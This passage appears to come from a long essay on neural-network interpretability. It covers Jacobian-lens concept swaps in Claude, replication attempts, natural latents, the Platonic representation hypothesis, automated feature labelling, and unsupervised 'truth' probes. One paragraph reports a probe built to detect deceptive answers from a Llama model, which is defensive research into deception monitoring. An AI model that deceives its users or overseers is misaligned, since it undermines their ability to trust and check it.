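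The same swap can change the answers to different questions. After the researchers swapped "France" for "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. But swaps worked less reliably over a wider range of concepts. Of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 succeeded, and 101 succeeded when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap.

These results show that token directions have effects, but other directions might have equally large ones. For a fairer comparison, the researchers built a vector for each concept from the model's activations when it was asked about that concept, without using the lens. They then split each vector into a J-space part, which held a median of only 6–7% of its variance, and a remainder. In one test, the model had to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping the item's J-space part for another item's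 put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainders, rescaled to the same size as the J-space parts, did so in 5%.

The lens is built to measure something close to naming an item, so the test with unstated steps is more informative. In that test, the J-space part of a separately constructed vector changed the answer in 61% of trials, and the remainder changed it in 28%. When the researchers held the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values, the remainder changed the answer in only 6% of trials, which suggests that most of its effect passed through the J-space.

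Some behaviour didn't depend on these directions. When asked to continue a Spanish passage, the model wrote fluent Spanish whether or not the researchers swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French". But when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named García Márquez without the swap and Victor Hugo with it. In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest token directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. The most extensive version of this test reduced accuracy almost to zero on questions with unstated steps, but barely affected multiple-choice questions or sentiment classification.

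### What commentators and replicators doubted

The study's title refers to a theory of consciousness in which information becomes conscious by entering a workspace that many brain processes can read. Anthropic invited outside experts to respond. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues assess both the comparison with the brain and the evidence about the model.

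Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long accept that the model has a privileged set of representations, but are less sure that these belong to one connected system. Some may be useful for arithmetic and others for creative writing, each through its own mechanism. They also see a possible selection effect. Because the lens selects directions that influence later output, we should expect it to find ones with large effects inside the model, even if those directions have little else in common.

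Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, is convinced models store intermediate results in some kind of "cognitive space" but doesn't see "anything canonical" about using the lens to reach it. SAEs and probes are other ways to look for it. Nanda and two collaborators repeated parts of the study on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. The results for multilingual prompts and typos replicated, and swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported. The poetry and arithmetic results failed to replicate, though Nanda thinks the weaker model or mistakes in the replication could explain this.

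The replication also left it unclear whether Qwen reasons through unstated steps. Swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. The vectors for "France" and "Paris" may be so closely related that swapping one partly swaps the other. If so, a successful swap doesn't show that the model reasons from France to Paris. The Anthropic researchers had checked for this in Sonnet 4.5, where swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer. Nanda found that persuasive for Claude, and suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy for the test to distinguish between the two explanations.

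*J-Space* describes a test on a smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, using a prompt about an animal that spins webs. The lens's top word in layers 22 to 24 was "spiders". This result supports using the lens to read activations, but it isn't causal evidence because the article reports no swaps on Gemma.

### Privileged in the network or in the method?

Token directions are defined using words, but some of the evidence for them doesn't depend on words. In the middle layers, the MLPs amplify token directions about ten times as strongly as random directions, while they amplify the output directions of single neurons no more than random ones. Butlin and colleagues' selection effect might explain part of this difference. It is less clear how it would explain the results for concept vectors that the researchers constructed without the lens. The effects of those vectors were still concentrated in the small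 part of each vector that lies in J-space.

Nanda suggests why words might matter inside the model. If many circuits write and read the concept "basketball", it helps for them all to use the same direction. Almost any direction would do, but the concept is often used to output the word "basketball", so training may gradually pull the shared direction towards the one that produces the word. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

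The exact list of directions, however, comes from the method. The lens gives each vocabulary token its own direction, so "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien" may each have one, while sheepdogs may have none because the vocabulary lacks a token for them. An estimated 25 or so token directions are active at a time, but Dehaene and Naccache point out that several of those tokens may describe a single object. In some layers, the MLPs amplified the SAE features closest to the J-space even more than the token directions. The Anthropic researchers take this as a sign that the lens only approximates the directions the model uses.

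Which directions matter also depends on which behaviour one measures. To continue a text with lines of a fixed width, a model has to count the characters in each line. In one such passage, the Jacobian lens showed no number words, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When someone asked for the length of the line, number words appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model must therefore use something outside these token directions to break lines. A lens that measured effects on line breaks might find it and miss much of what the Jacobian lens finds.

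A direction is causally privileged only relative to a particular effect. Once we specify the effect, the network determines which directions produce it, so the answer isn't subjective. But the phrase "the privileged directions of this layer" is incomplete unless it names the effect. The lens also leaves open a concept's extension, the set of things the concept applies to, because it labels a direction "Spanish" based only on what the direction makes the model output.

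In August 2026, another proposal used "privileged" for a geometry centred on the direction of the token a model is about to produce. This geometry differs from both the J-space and the extreme coordinates that Elhage and colleagues found, and the case for it mixes statistical and causal measurements. The term has no agreed meaning, so two studies that report privileged directions don't necessarily support each other.

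### Which causal claims generalise

When many explanations pass a test, researchers can still rank them by how faithfully they reproduce the network's behaviour, whether they leave out anything that matters, how simple they are and how well they predict new cases. Méloux and colleagues recommend combining several of these criteria. They also consider the view that an explanation needn't be unique if it helps people to predict or control a network. For example, they cite a dispute in which Makelov and colleagues warned that some interventions may activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent how a network normally works. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that the resulting explanations are still useful for predicting and controlling its behaviour.

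Both sides of that dispute could be right, since they wanted different things from an explanation. An engineer who needs to change one output can use any of several directions that work. Someone who wants to know what a direction represents has to choose among them, and a ranking doesn't help if the top directions all have perfect scores.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) propose that when the available tests can't distinguish between several hypotheses, we should claim only what holds under all of them, instead of trying to pick one. They call such a set of hypotheses an equivalence class. In the XOR network, we can claim that changing a certain neuron flips the output, since that is true under all 45,543 readings, but not that the neuron computes "and" if it computes something else under some of them.

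They use a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to match claims with evidence, and illustrate it with a model that refuses harmful requests:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Activations predict refusal | One can read off refusal from this layer | This layer produces refusal |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | The change has this effect under the conditions tested | This is the only mechanism, or it will work on new kinds of prompt |
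| For one harmful prompt that the model answered, a certain change would have made it refuse | The change would have worked in that case | The change works for other prompts |

By this standard, swapping "spider" and "ant" gives good evidence about what that swap does on the tested prompts. Saying that the "spider" direction is how the model represents spiders is a much stronger claim, because it rules out other directions that might pass the same test.

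Using more kinds of intervention can make an equivalence class smaller. Joshi and colleagues compare this to having two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at or weighing the filings won't show which one is magnetised, but a magnet will. In a language model, the limit may be the available texts rather than the tools, for example if their sentiment and topic always change together.

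## Do separately trained networks arrive at the same concepts?

A causal test can show that one network relies on a certain direction, but not that another network would use anything similar. If networks with different architectures and training data arrived at the same concepts, one possible explanation would be that the world, or the task of predicting it, favours some concepts over others. Agreement between networks would then be evidence for a naturalness ordering, without the need to compare the lengths of definitions in the language of physics.

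The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed one version of this idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis. It holds that a short summary of a physical system is usually enough to predict its effects on distant things, that these summaries are roughly the concepts people use, and that many different kinds of mind would learn them. For example, a cook needs to know the temperature of a pan of water but not the position of every molecule in it.

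### Natural latents

A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latents. A latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** given the latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so someone who knows the latent learns nothing more about one part by looking at the other.
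- **Redundancy:** someone who sees only X₁ can work out the latent, and so can someone who sees only X₂.

A weaker form of redundancy requires only that one can still recover the latent after leaving out any one part. It differs from the stronger form only when there are more than two parts.

Suppose Alice has a natural latent A and Bob has a natural latent B. By redundancy, there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Bob makes the same predictions as Alice, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal in his model too. Mediation makes X₁ and X₂ independent given B, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are also independent given B. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if both are constant, so each value of B allows only one value of A. B therefore determines A. The same argument with A and B swapped shows that A determines B.

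The first half of the proof uses only the redundancy of Alice's latent A and the mediation of Bob's latent B, so B determines A even if B also contains a lot of other information. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only a redundant latent is guaranteed to be a function of whatever mediating latent Bob uses. Bob could use X₁ itself, which trivially meets the mediation condition, or he could use X₂. Alice's latent is a function of Bob's in both cases only if she can compute it from either part alone.

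### Rolling a biased die

Suppose someone rolls a die 1,000 times without knowing its bias (the probability of each face). Given the bias, the rolls are independent, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy holds only approximately, because any 999 of the rolls give almost the same estimate of the bias as all 1,000. The error bounds in the theorem grow with the number of parts, so Wentworth and Lorell treat the first 500 rolls as one part and the last 500 as the other. If the die lands on six a quarter of the time, each half will typically give an estimate between 0.23 and 0.27 for the probability of a six.

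In a similar example in *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice thinks of the numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob's model is a neural network with messy internals. If a researcher finds activations in Bob's network that mediate between two batches of rolls, those activations must approximately encode the die's bias, perhaps along with other information. If the researcher can estimate activations from either batch alone, the bias must approximately determine them, although they may capture only part of it, such as how often the die shows a 1 or a 2. Activations that meet both conditions are approximately equivalent to what Alice calls the bias.

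"Approximately" here means that one latent may leave a few bits of the other undetermined. Wentworth and Lorell calculate this for a coin flipped in two batches of 1,000, with every bias equally likely beforehand. Whether the first batch has more heads or more tails is one bit of information, and the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of it uncertain, mostly because of nearly fair coins. By the theorem, the coin's bias then leaves at most about 0.12 bits of it uncertain. The majority is redundant but not natural, because it doesn't mediate. Batches with 900 heads and 510 heads have the same majority but lead to very different predictions about the next batch.

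*Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* reports a small test on real data. A clustering algorithm ran twice on measurements of about 150 iris flowers, from different starting conditions. The cluster labels carried about 1.57 bits of information, and knowing a flower's label from one run left 0.22 bits of uncertainty about its label from the other. The two runs also made slightly different predictions about new flowers, and the theory has no error bound for this difference. The theory also requires the two agents to divide the world into the same parts. Wentworth is usually willing to assume that they share a notion of which things are near each other in space and time.

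Even exact natural latents don't settle which concept a feature picks out or whether a privileged basis exists. If X₁ and X₂ come from photographs without wolves, a latent for "dog" and a latent for "dog or wolf" always have the same value, so each determines the other. The theorem also doesn't determine the coordinates in which two agents represent the information they share. Any reversible recoding of a natural latent is also natural, so the pair "dog" and "indoors" has no advantage over the two mixtures in the rotated layer.

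### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data and with different objectives are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

Two networks may have different numbers of neurons, so Huh and colleagues compare how similar each network makes pairs of inputs. If f(x) is a network's activation vector for input x, the similarity of x and y is the dot product f(x)·f(y). The table of all these similarities is the network's kernel. For the layer with "dog" and "indoors", it is:

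| | Dog in a room | Dog in a field | Empty room | Empty field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in a room | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog in a field | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty room | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Empty field | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kernel alignment is a measure of how alike two kernels are. To compare a vision model with a language model, Huh and colleagues gave pictures from Wikipedia to the first and their captions to the second. For each picture and its caption, they found the k nearest neighbours in each model and calculated

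alignment = average of (number of neighbours in common) / k.

Language models that were better at predicting text aligned better with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were also more similar to one another. But the highest alignment between vision and language was only 0.16, meaning that on average the models shared fewer than two of ten nearest neighbours (k = 10). Chance would give about 0.01 for 1,024 pairs. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 reflects noise or major differences.

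They suggest three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and simplicity bias narrows the choice further. They also prove convergence for an idealised world, in which a network learns to tell observations that occur close together in time from observations paired at random. Under certain conditions, the best such network has the kernel

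f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + c

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together, and c is a constant. If every event produces exactly one picture and exactly one caption, these probabilities are the same for pictures as for captions, so both networks learn the same kernel, up to the constant. Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and it is hard to imagine a picture that conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". As one would expect from this argument, more detailed captions increased the alignment.

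### Correcting for the size of the models

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models can seem more alike merely because they are larger. Some similarity measures have a chance level that rises with the number of dimensions. One is linear CKA, which compares two whole kernels at once, somewhat like a correlation. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs, which raises the best score expected by chance.

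Their correction is to shuffle the captions, so that each picture has the wrong one, and repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. Many shuffles give a distribution of chance scores. If τ is the score that only about 5% of them exceed, and the maximum possible score is 1, then

corrected score = (score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if the score is below τ.

A raw score of 0.4 with τ = 0.3 becomes 0.14, for example.

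Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correction lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for the nearest-neighbour measure stayed near 0.85. The models also matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those items were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

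The loss of global agreement may partly come from the correction itself. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that the threshold for CKA tends to follow the pair of layers with the highest chance level, even if another pair is the best real match. For the LLaMA-1 language models, the correction changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared layers chosen in advance, the corrected trend stayed positive. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

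*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that models agree about which items are related, near and far, but much less about distances, so the contrast between local and global is the wrong one. The researchers connected all the items in each model by the shortest possible set of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counted the links that two models shared. This overlap also tended to grow with model size after the correction. When they required the lengths of the shared links to match as well, the scores fell and the trend flattened, and the same happened for nearest neighbours. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the trees add little evidence of agreement on a larger scale.

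Even the local agreement is coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared a vision model and a language model on larger collections of pictures and captions. When alignment was measured over each item's k = 10 nearest neighbours, it fell from 0.135 for 1,024 pairs to 0.008 for 15 million. A larger collection contains closer neighbours, so agreeing on the nearest 10 depends on finer distinctions. For a picture of a car, the nearest neighbour in the vision model might be another car in the same pose, while in the language model it might be a caption that names the same make. When k was instead set to 1% of the collection, alignment stayed stable.

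Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to this change of scale. But pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so fine agreement is possible. Vision and language models seem to share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently. This makes it less likely that agreement between them can settle fairly fine distinctions, such as whether a feature means "dog" or "dog or wolf".

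### Translating between models

If two models arrange texts in the same way, it should be possible to translate one model's vectors into the other's. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for models that turn a text into a single vector, without using data on which vectors belonged to the same text. Their method, vec2vec, maps both models' vectors into a shared space, and from there into either model's space. The translator is trained to produce vectors that other networks, trained alongside it, can't distinguish from genuine ones. It is also trained to preserve the similarities between vectors, and to leave a vector almost unchanged when it is translated into the other model's space and back.

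Jha and colleagues tested whether each translated vector was closest to the correct one among 8,192 candidates. For models built on different base networks, the match was correct in 82–100% of cases, compared with almost none before translation. Vectors from models that shared a base network matched almost perfectly without translation, so those pairs provide little evidence about convergence. Training was unstable, and the researchers kept the best of several attempts.

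The success with different base networks is strong evidence that text models share a structure, because the translator had only the shapes of two clouds of vectors. But it had learned from web searches and Wikipedia, and its accuracy for pairs with different base networks was much lower on medical records, at 60% for one pair and 1% for another. Perhaps the models arrange medical texts differently, or perhaps the translator had never seen any. Jha and colleagues limit their hypothesis to models with the same objective and the same kind of data.

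Later work uses simpler maps. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) aligns embedding spaces with linear transformations. Koepke and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Gupta and colleagues that a rotation or reflection can translate between separately trained models of images and text. Koepke and colleagues also say that many translation results come from restricted settings, such as datasets with only 100 image categories.

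### The same similarities with different coordinates or contents

The need for translation shows that the models don't share coordinates. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) accordingly states the Platonic hypothesis as convergence "up to some transform". The kernel table above would be the same for the rotated layer. For example, a dog in a room becomes (0, 1.41) and a dog in a field becomes (0.71, 0.71), but their dot product is still 1. Kernel alignment between the two layers is therefore perfect, although one has a "dog" neuron and the other does not. Comparisons of single neurons or SAE entries can detect such differences, and they find only partial agreement between networks.

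Two layers can also have the same kernel but represent different things. Suppose a second network has learned "dog or wolf" where the first has learned "dog". Their kernels are identical on these four photographs. A photograph of a wolf would distinguish them, unless both networks responded to it. The disjunction problem would then remain.

Suppose a third network sorts emails by whether they are urgent and whether they are long. Its four kinds of email have the same kernel as the four photographs. A translator that used only the shape of the data could match a dog in a room with a long, urgent email, and a dog in a field with either a short, urgent email or a long, non-urgent one. Real data have far more structure than four points, which is presumably why vec2vec can find the right match. But that structure only relates a network's states to each other, and their connection to dogs or emails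 has to come from the inputs.

Networks can also learn the same relations and still disagree about distances. Shi and colleagues prove this for two idealised networks that learn from the same pairs of observations with different training objectives. As the data grow, a squared distance D in the first network corresponds to

2(1 − e^(−D/2t))

in the second, where t is a positive constant. With t = 0.5, squared distances of 1, 2 and 4 become 1.26, 1.73 and 1.96. The order is the same, so every item keeps its neighbours, but the proportions are very different. This matches the pattern that Gröger and colleagues found. It doesn't establish that the cause is the same in large models, and some of the predictions of Shi and colleagues failed in networks that didn't meet their assumptions.

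### Is the agreement about the world or about people?

People took the photographs in these experiments, wrote the captions and decided what was worth photographing or describing. Even satellites and medical scanners record what people built them to detect. Networks may therefore be converging on a human description of the human-scale world, not on divisions that any mind would find. Koepke and colleagues say that one would expect overlapping internet data to produce broad agreement about categories. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that a set of activation vectors depends on the test inputs as well as on the model, so the models alone are unlikely to explain their alignment. Huh and colleagues acknowledge a related bias, which is that researchers often try to build systems that reason like people.

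Agreement between different kinds of data is some evidence against this. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur near each other in photographs, and again using language models trained on text. The two arrangements were roughly the same, and both resembled human colour perception. Writers don't base their colour words on pixel statistics, so something outside the text must explain the match. But it could be human vision, because cameras record red, green and blue to suit human eyes.

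A better reply is that although the data come from humans, they don't fully determine a network's internal arrangement. They limit what the network should predict, but many different arrangements would make the same predictions. If networks still end up with similar arrangements, shared data can't be the whole explanation. Natural latents could supply the rest, because the theorem applies wherever the observations come from. The two agents don't even need to learn from the same sources, as long as their predictions about the two parts in question agree.

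This reply supports only part of the original hope. A latent is natural only relative to certain observations and a way of dividing them into parts, so a mind with other instruments, or one that worked at the scale of atoms, might have different natural latents. The evidence also comes mostly from networks that share training methods and a bias towards simple functions, and these shared factors, rather than the structure of the world, could explain the similar arrangements. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by training very different kinds of network on recordings that nobody selected or labelled, such as sound and video from the same stretch of reef.

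## Can an interpretability method rely on naturalness when it names a feature?

Even if two networks have learned the same concept, researchers still have to work out which concept it is. They usually infer it from a sample of inputs that activate the feature. Many labels fit any finite sample, so the researchers are in much the same position as the network during training. If a feature fires for 20 pictures of dogs, "dog", "pet" and "dog or wolf" may all describe every picture.

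### How a feature gets its label

An SAE can have millions of features, far too many for people to label by hand. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents an open-source pipeline in which language models label them instead. An explainer model reads excerpts in which a feature is active and writes a short label. A scorer model then uses the label to predict where the feature is active in new excerpts. *C²R* (2026) uses a typical set-up, in which the explainer sees 15 excerpts and the scorer judges 15 others. Its scorer agreed with human judges 97.3% of the time, so it can replace them. But a language model trained on human writing probably favours the same concepts as people do, so this agreement is no evidence that those concepts are the network's.

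Whether a test catches a wrong label depends heavily on the excerpts it uses. Suppose a feature responds to dogs but not to wolves, and the explainer labels it "dog or wolf". If one excerpt in 1,000 mentions a wolf, a random set of 50 excerpts on which the feature is inactive will include a wolf only about 5% of the time, so the wrong label will usually score as well as the right one. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds a harder test, which uses inactive excerpts where another feature with a similar direction fires. If the features for dogs and wolves have similar directions, this test is much more likely to include wolves. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues class a label as weakly supported if it rests only on selected activating examples. For stronger support, they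 ask for hard cases like these and a label that distinguishes the feature from similar ones.

### One direction with three meanings

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) is the classic warning about labels based on top examples. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied the vector that BERT, an early language model from Google, outputs for a whole sentence. They picked a coordinate of that vector and read the ten sentences from each dataset with the highest values. For coordinate 221, the top questions from the website Quora asked what particular songs mean. The top sentences from one set of Wikipedia passages described events on particular dates, such as a wartime air battle. In the top sentences from a collection of novels, characters took hold of documents, business cards and walkie-talkies.

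A reader could confidently label the coordinate from any one of these lists, but that label would be wrong for the other two collections. Across four collections, the researchers found an average of 2.5 different patterns per coordinate. Random directions looked just as meaningful as coordinates. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the lists for coordinates and 82% of those for random directions, but in only 14% of random sets of sentences.

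Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to the shape of BERT's activation space. Each collection occupies its own region, and sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The sentences in a collection that lie furthest along any given direction are therefore likely to be neighbours and to have something in common.

The directions weren't meaningless, though. The researchers also looked for words that became steadily more or less common along a coordinate. About 6% of the pairs of words and coordinates had the same trend in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages, compared with about 3% expected if the trends in the two collections were unrelated. But more than a fifth of the pairs had a trend within a single collection, so most trends found in one collection did not carry over to the other.

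### What label scores measure

Testing a label on new examples guards against this illusion only if the score depends on the label. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) asked how well a scorer can do while ignoring the label. In a common test called fuzzing, the scorer sees an excerpt with some words marked and judges whether the marked words fit the label. The software marks the words that strongly activate the feature if it is active in the excerpt, and random words otherwise. In the GPT-2 results stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, active excerpts averaged 1.9 marks and inactive ones 3.6.

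A rule that only counts the marks, given how many the inactive excerpts carry, was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over active and inactive excerpts. Language models that had read the labels were right 83.8% of the time. Chen found no sign that two of these models were counting marks, and did not show that published comparisons between features are wrong. But the result means that a score of 84% is weak evidence of a label's quality.

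Chen proposes that a score should count as evidence for a label only if the score beats every rule that ignores the label and the score from another feature's label does not. One scoring model easily met the second condition on random excerpts from ordinary text. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the true activations when it was given the right label, and 0.01 when it was given a wrong one. The right labels carried information about the activations but left most of their variation unexplained.

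Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire got better results for single neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, they had AI agents investigate neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and describe them. Given a description, a model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is an easy comparison. A harder test was to write new text from the description alone. Some of this text made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens, and such descriptions are hard to dismiss as accidents of the sample. But the test can miss a label that is too narrow, because a passage written from the label "dog" would also activate a neuron for "dog or wolf".

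A label can also fit its feature well without singling it out. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 hand-labelled SAE features and found that 82% shared their label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 features in 18 layers. These features may have different functions or respond to different plural nouns, and the label leaves out whatever distinguishes them.

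A plausible label also does not show that the network learned anything. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare the problem to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "brain activity" that predicted social emotions. This happened because they did not correct for the number of statistical comparisons. Several interpretability methods likewise give convincing explanations of networks with random weights. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against stated alternatives.

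### The search for a "truth" direction

Some researchers avoid examples labelled by people and search for a concept by its logical shape. The best-known case is truth. In 2022 Collin Burns, Haotian Ye, Dan Klein and Jacob Steinhardt looked for a direction in language models that separates true statements from false ones, without telling the method which were which. They turned each question into two statements, such as "Are bats blind? Yes" and "Are bats blind? No", and recorded the model's activation vector for each. They then trained a probe, whose output is between 0 and 1, to make this quantity small:

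[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

Here p⁺ is the probe's output for the "yes" statement and p⁻ its output for the "no" statement. The first term is zero if the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its denial should. The second term stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probes were on average four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers.

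The alignment researcher Kaarel Hänni describes this as a general recipe of writing down the relations that a concept satisfies and then looking for something in the network that satisfies them. Hänni expected that convoluted meanings would often satisfy the relations too. For example, a person's preferences between gambles should obey certain axioms, but a ranking of gambles by the expected value of any quantity also obeys them. Hänni hoped that a search restricted to features the network has learned would mostly find reasonable concepts.

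In 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that the conditions for truth barely narrow the choice. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as having an even number of letters, a probe can output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions that have the property, and the reverse for all others. The two outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the quantity above is zero.

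The proof allows any probe, however complicated, but a linear probe can find only what the activations store linearly, and a model is unlikely to store linearly whether a question has an even number of letters. So Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments in which they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The method often learned to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. When the prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice, the method often learned what Alice thought.

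"What Alice thinks" is harder to rule out by naturalness than "has an even number of letters". Any sensible ranking puts "true" above "has an even number of letters", but "what Alice thinks" and "what most people believe" are also natural concepts, and a language model needs both to predict text. Adding more rules of logic wouldn't exclude them either, because a person's beliefs can be consistent but false.

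Probes trained on labelled statements have a related weakness. In 2023 Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that some of them failed on simple negations of the kind of statement they were trained on. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, and later Lennart Bürger and colleagues, showed that training on both statements and their negations helps. By 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained a probe to detect deception in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The probe caught 95–99% of deceptive answers in their scenarios while flagging 1% of ordinary replies, but they did not consider this good enough for a robust defence.

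The labels "true" and "what most people believe" disagree on common misconceptions, such as the belief that bats are blind. Testing a probe on these misconceptions can show which label it follows on questions that experts have settled. The labels may also disagree on questions that nobody can answer, where a truth probe would be most valuable, but there are no known answers to score the probe against.

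### Patterns that people can't see

Automatic labelling and the search for truth both start from concepts that people already have, but a network may rely on others. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues changed photographs very slightly so that a network misclassified them, for example by labelling a dog as a cat. They then trained a new network only on the altered pictures, using the wrong labels. A person would see dogs labelled "cat" in this training set, yet the new network classified unaltered photographs well. The invisible changes must therefore have contained patterns that real cats also have. When the researchers removed such patterns from training images, networks trained on those images were harder to fool but less accurate.

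Philosophers had mostly assumed that the useful predicates are the ones that strike people as natural. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) argues that results on adversarial examples reopen the question of whether this is true. Quine's appeal to an evolved sense of similarity doesn't rule out other predicates that predict just as well or better.

Buckner warns against concluding that every predictive pattern is a real feature of the world. Some are artefacts, which carry information about their causes but owe much of their form to the process that produced them. A lens flare in a photograph shows where the light source is, but its row of bright discs wasn't in the scene. A pattern isn't an artefact just because people can't see it, though. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see real contrasts in plumage that are invisible to people.

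To tell whether a pattern is an artefact, Buckner suggests finding out which design choices produce which patterns, checking whether very different methods find the same pattern, and testing whether the pattern can be used to control things. If a pattern in a protein's structure helped chemists make the protein fold differently, it would be hard to call it an artefact. Buckner adds that the answer can depend on one's purpose, since a film director may add lens flares deliberately.

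Whether a pattern is real matters less when naming a feature. If a unit responds to a pattern that exists only because of how cameras compress images, an engineer needs to know about that pattern to predict the unit's responses. A label such as "cat" would pass a test on ordinary photographs but fail on photographs in which the compression pattern had been altered. The relevant ranking of patterns by naturalness here is the network's inductive bias, and the human ranking is useful only as far as it matches.

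### Six rankings and one wolf

Researchers have no ranking of concepts by fundamental physical properties, as Lewis's theory would require, but they can use several more practical ones.

| A concept ranks higher if | The ranking is relative to | Tie to the network's computation |
|---|---|---|
| Its verbal description is shorter | A language and its vocabulary | None for an image classifier, and an indirect one for a language model |
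| It allows sparser codes | A set of activations, a dictionary size and a definition of sparsity | Uses the activations, but not what later layers do with them |
| It is more prevalent | A collection of inputs | Common patterns affect more training steps |
| It needs a smaller weight norm | An architecture and a way of encoding inputs | Weight decay favours it, though training may not reach the minimum |
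| More models share it | The models and data compared | Similar training may have similar results |
| People judge its members more alike | The people asked and the comparisons offered | Only through data and labels that people produced |

These rankings can disagree even in a simple case. In 2016 Marco Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on photographs in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did, and it learned to detect snow. Suppose a unit in such a network fires for all the wolf photographs. It could stand for "wolf", "snow" or "wolf on snow".

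Choosing the shortest label rules out "wolf on snow" but leaves "wolf" and "snow" tied. Choosing by sparsity can favour "wolf on snow" because, as with "dog indoors", a single SAE entry for the combination can have a smaller penalty than separate entries for "wolf" and "snow". Choosing by prevalence also leaves "wolf" and "snow" tied in the training set, where they are equally common, but snow is far more common in photographs generally.

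Minimizing the weight norm selects a mixture of snow and wolf shape. Suppose snow reaches the unit through 100 inputs and the wolf's shape through four, all equal to 1 when the property is present, and the weighted sum has to reach 1 for a wolf on snow. The squared weights add up to 0.01 if the unit uses only the snow inputs, with a weight of 0.01 each, and to 0.25 if it uses only the shape inputs, with a weight of 0.25 each. The total is smallest, about 0.0096, when all 104 inputs have the same weight. The unit then reaches 0.96 for an empty snowfield and 0.04 for a wolf on grass, so it is almost entirely a snow detector.

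Other models trained on the same photographs would probably learn this shortcut too, so their features would also pick out snow, but models trained on photographs of wolves in zoos and forests would not learn it. People asked which pictures belong together would most likely group the wolves, especially if they knew the task was to identify animals.

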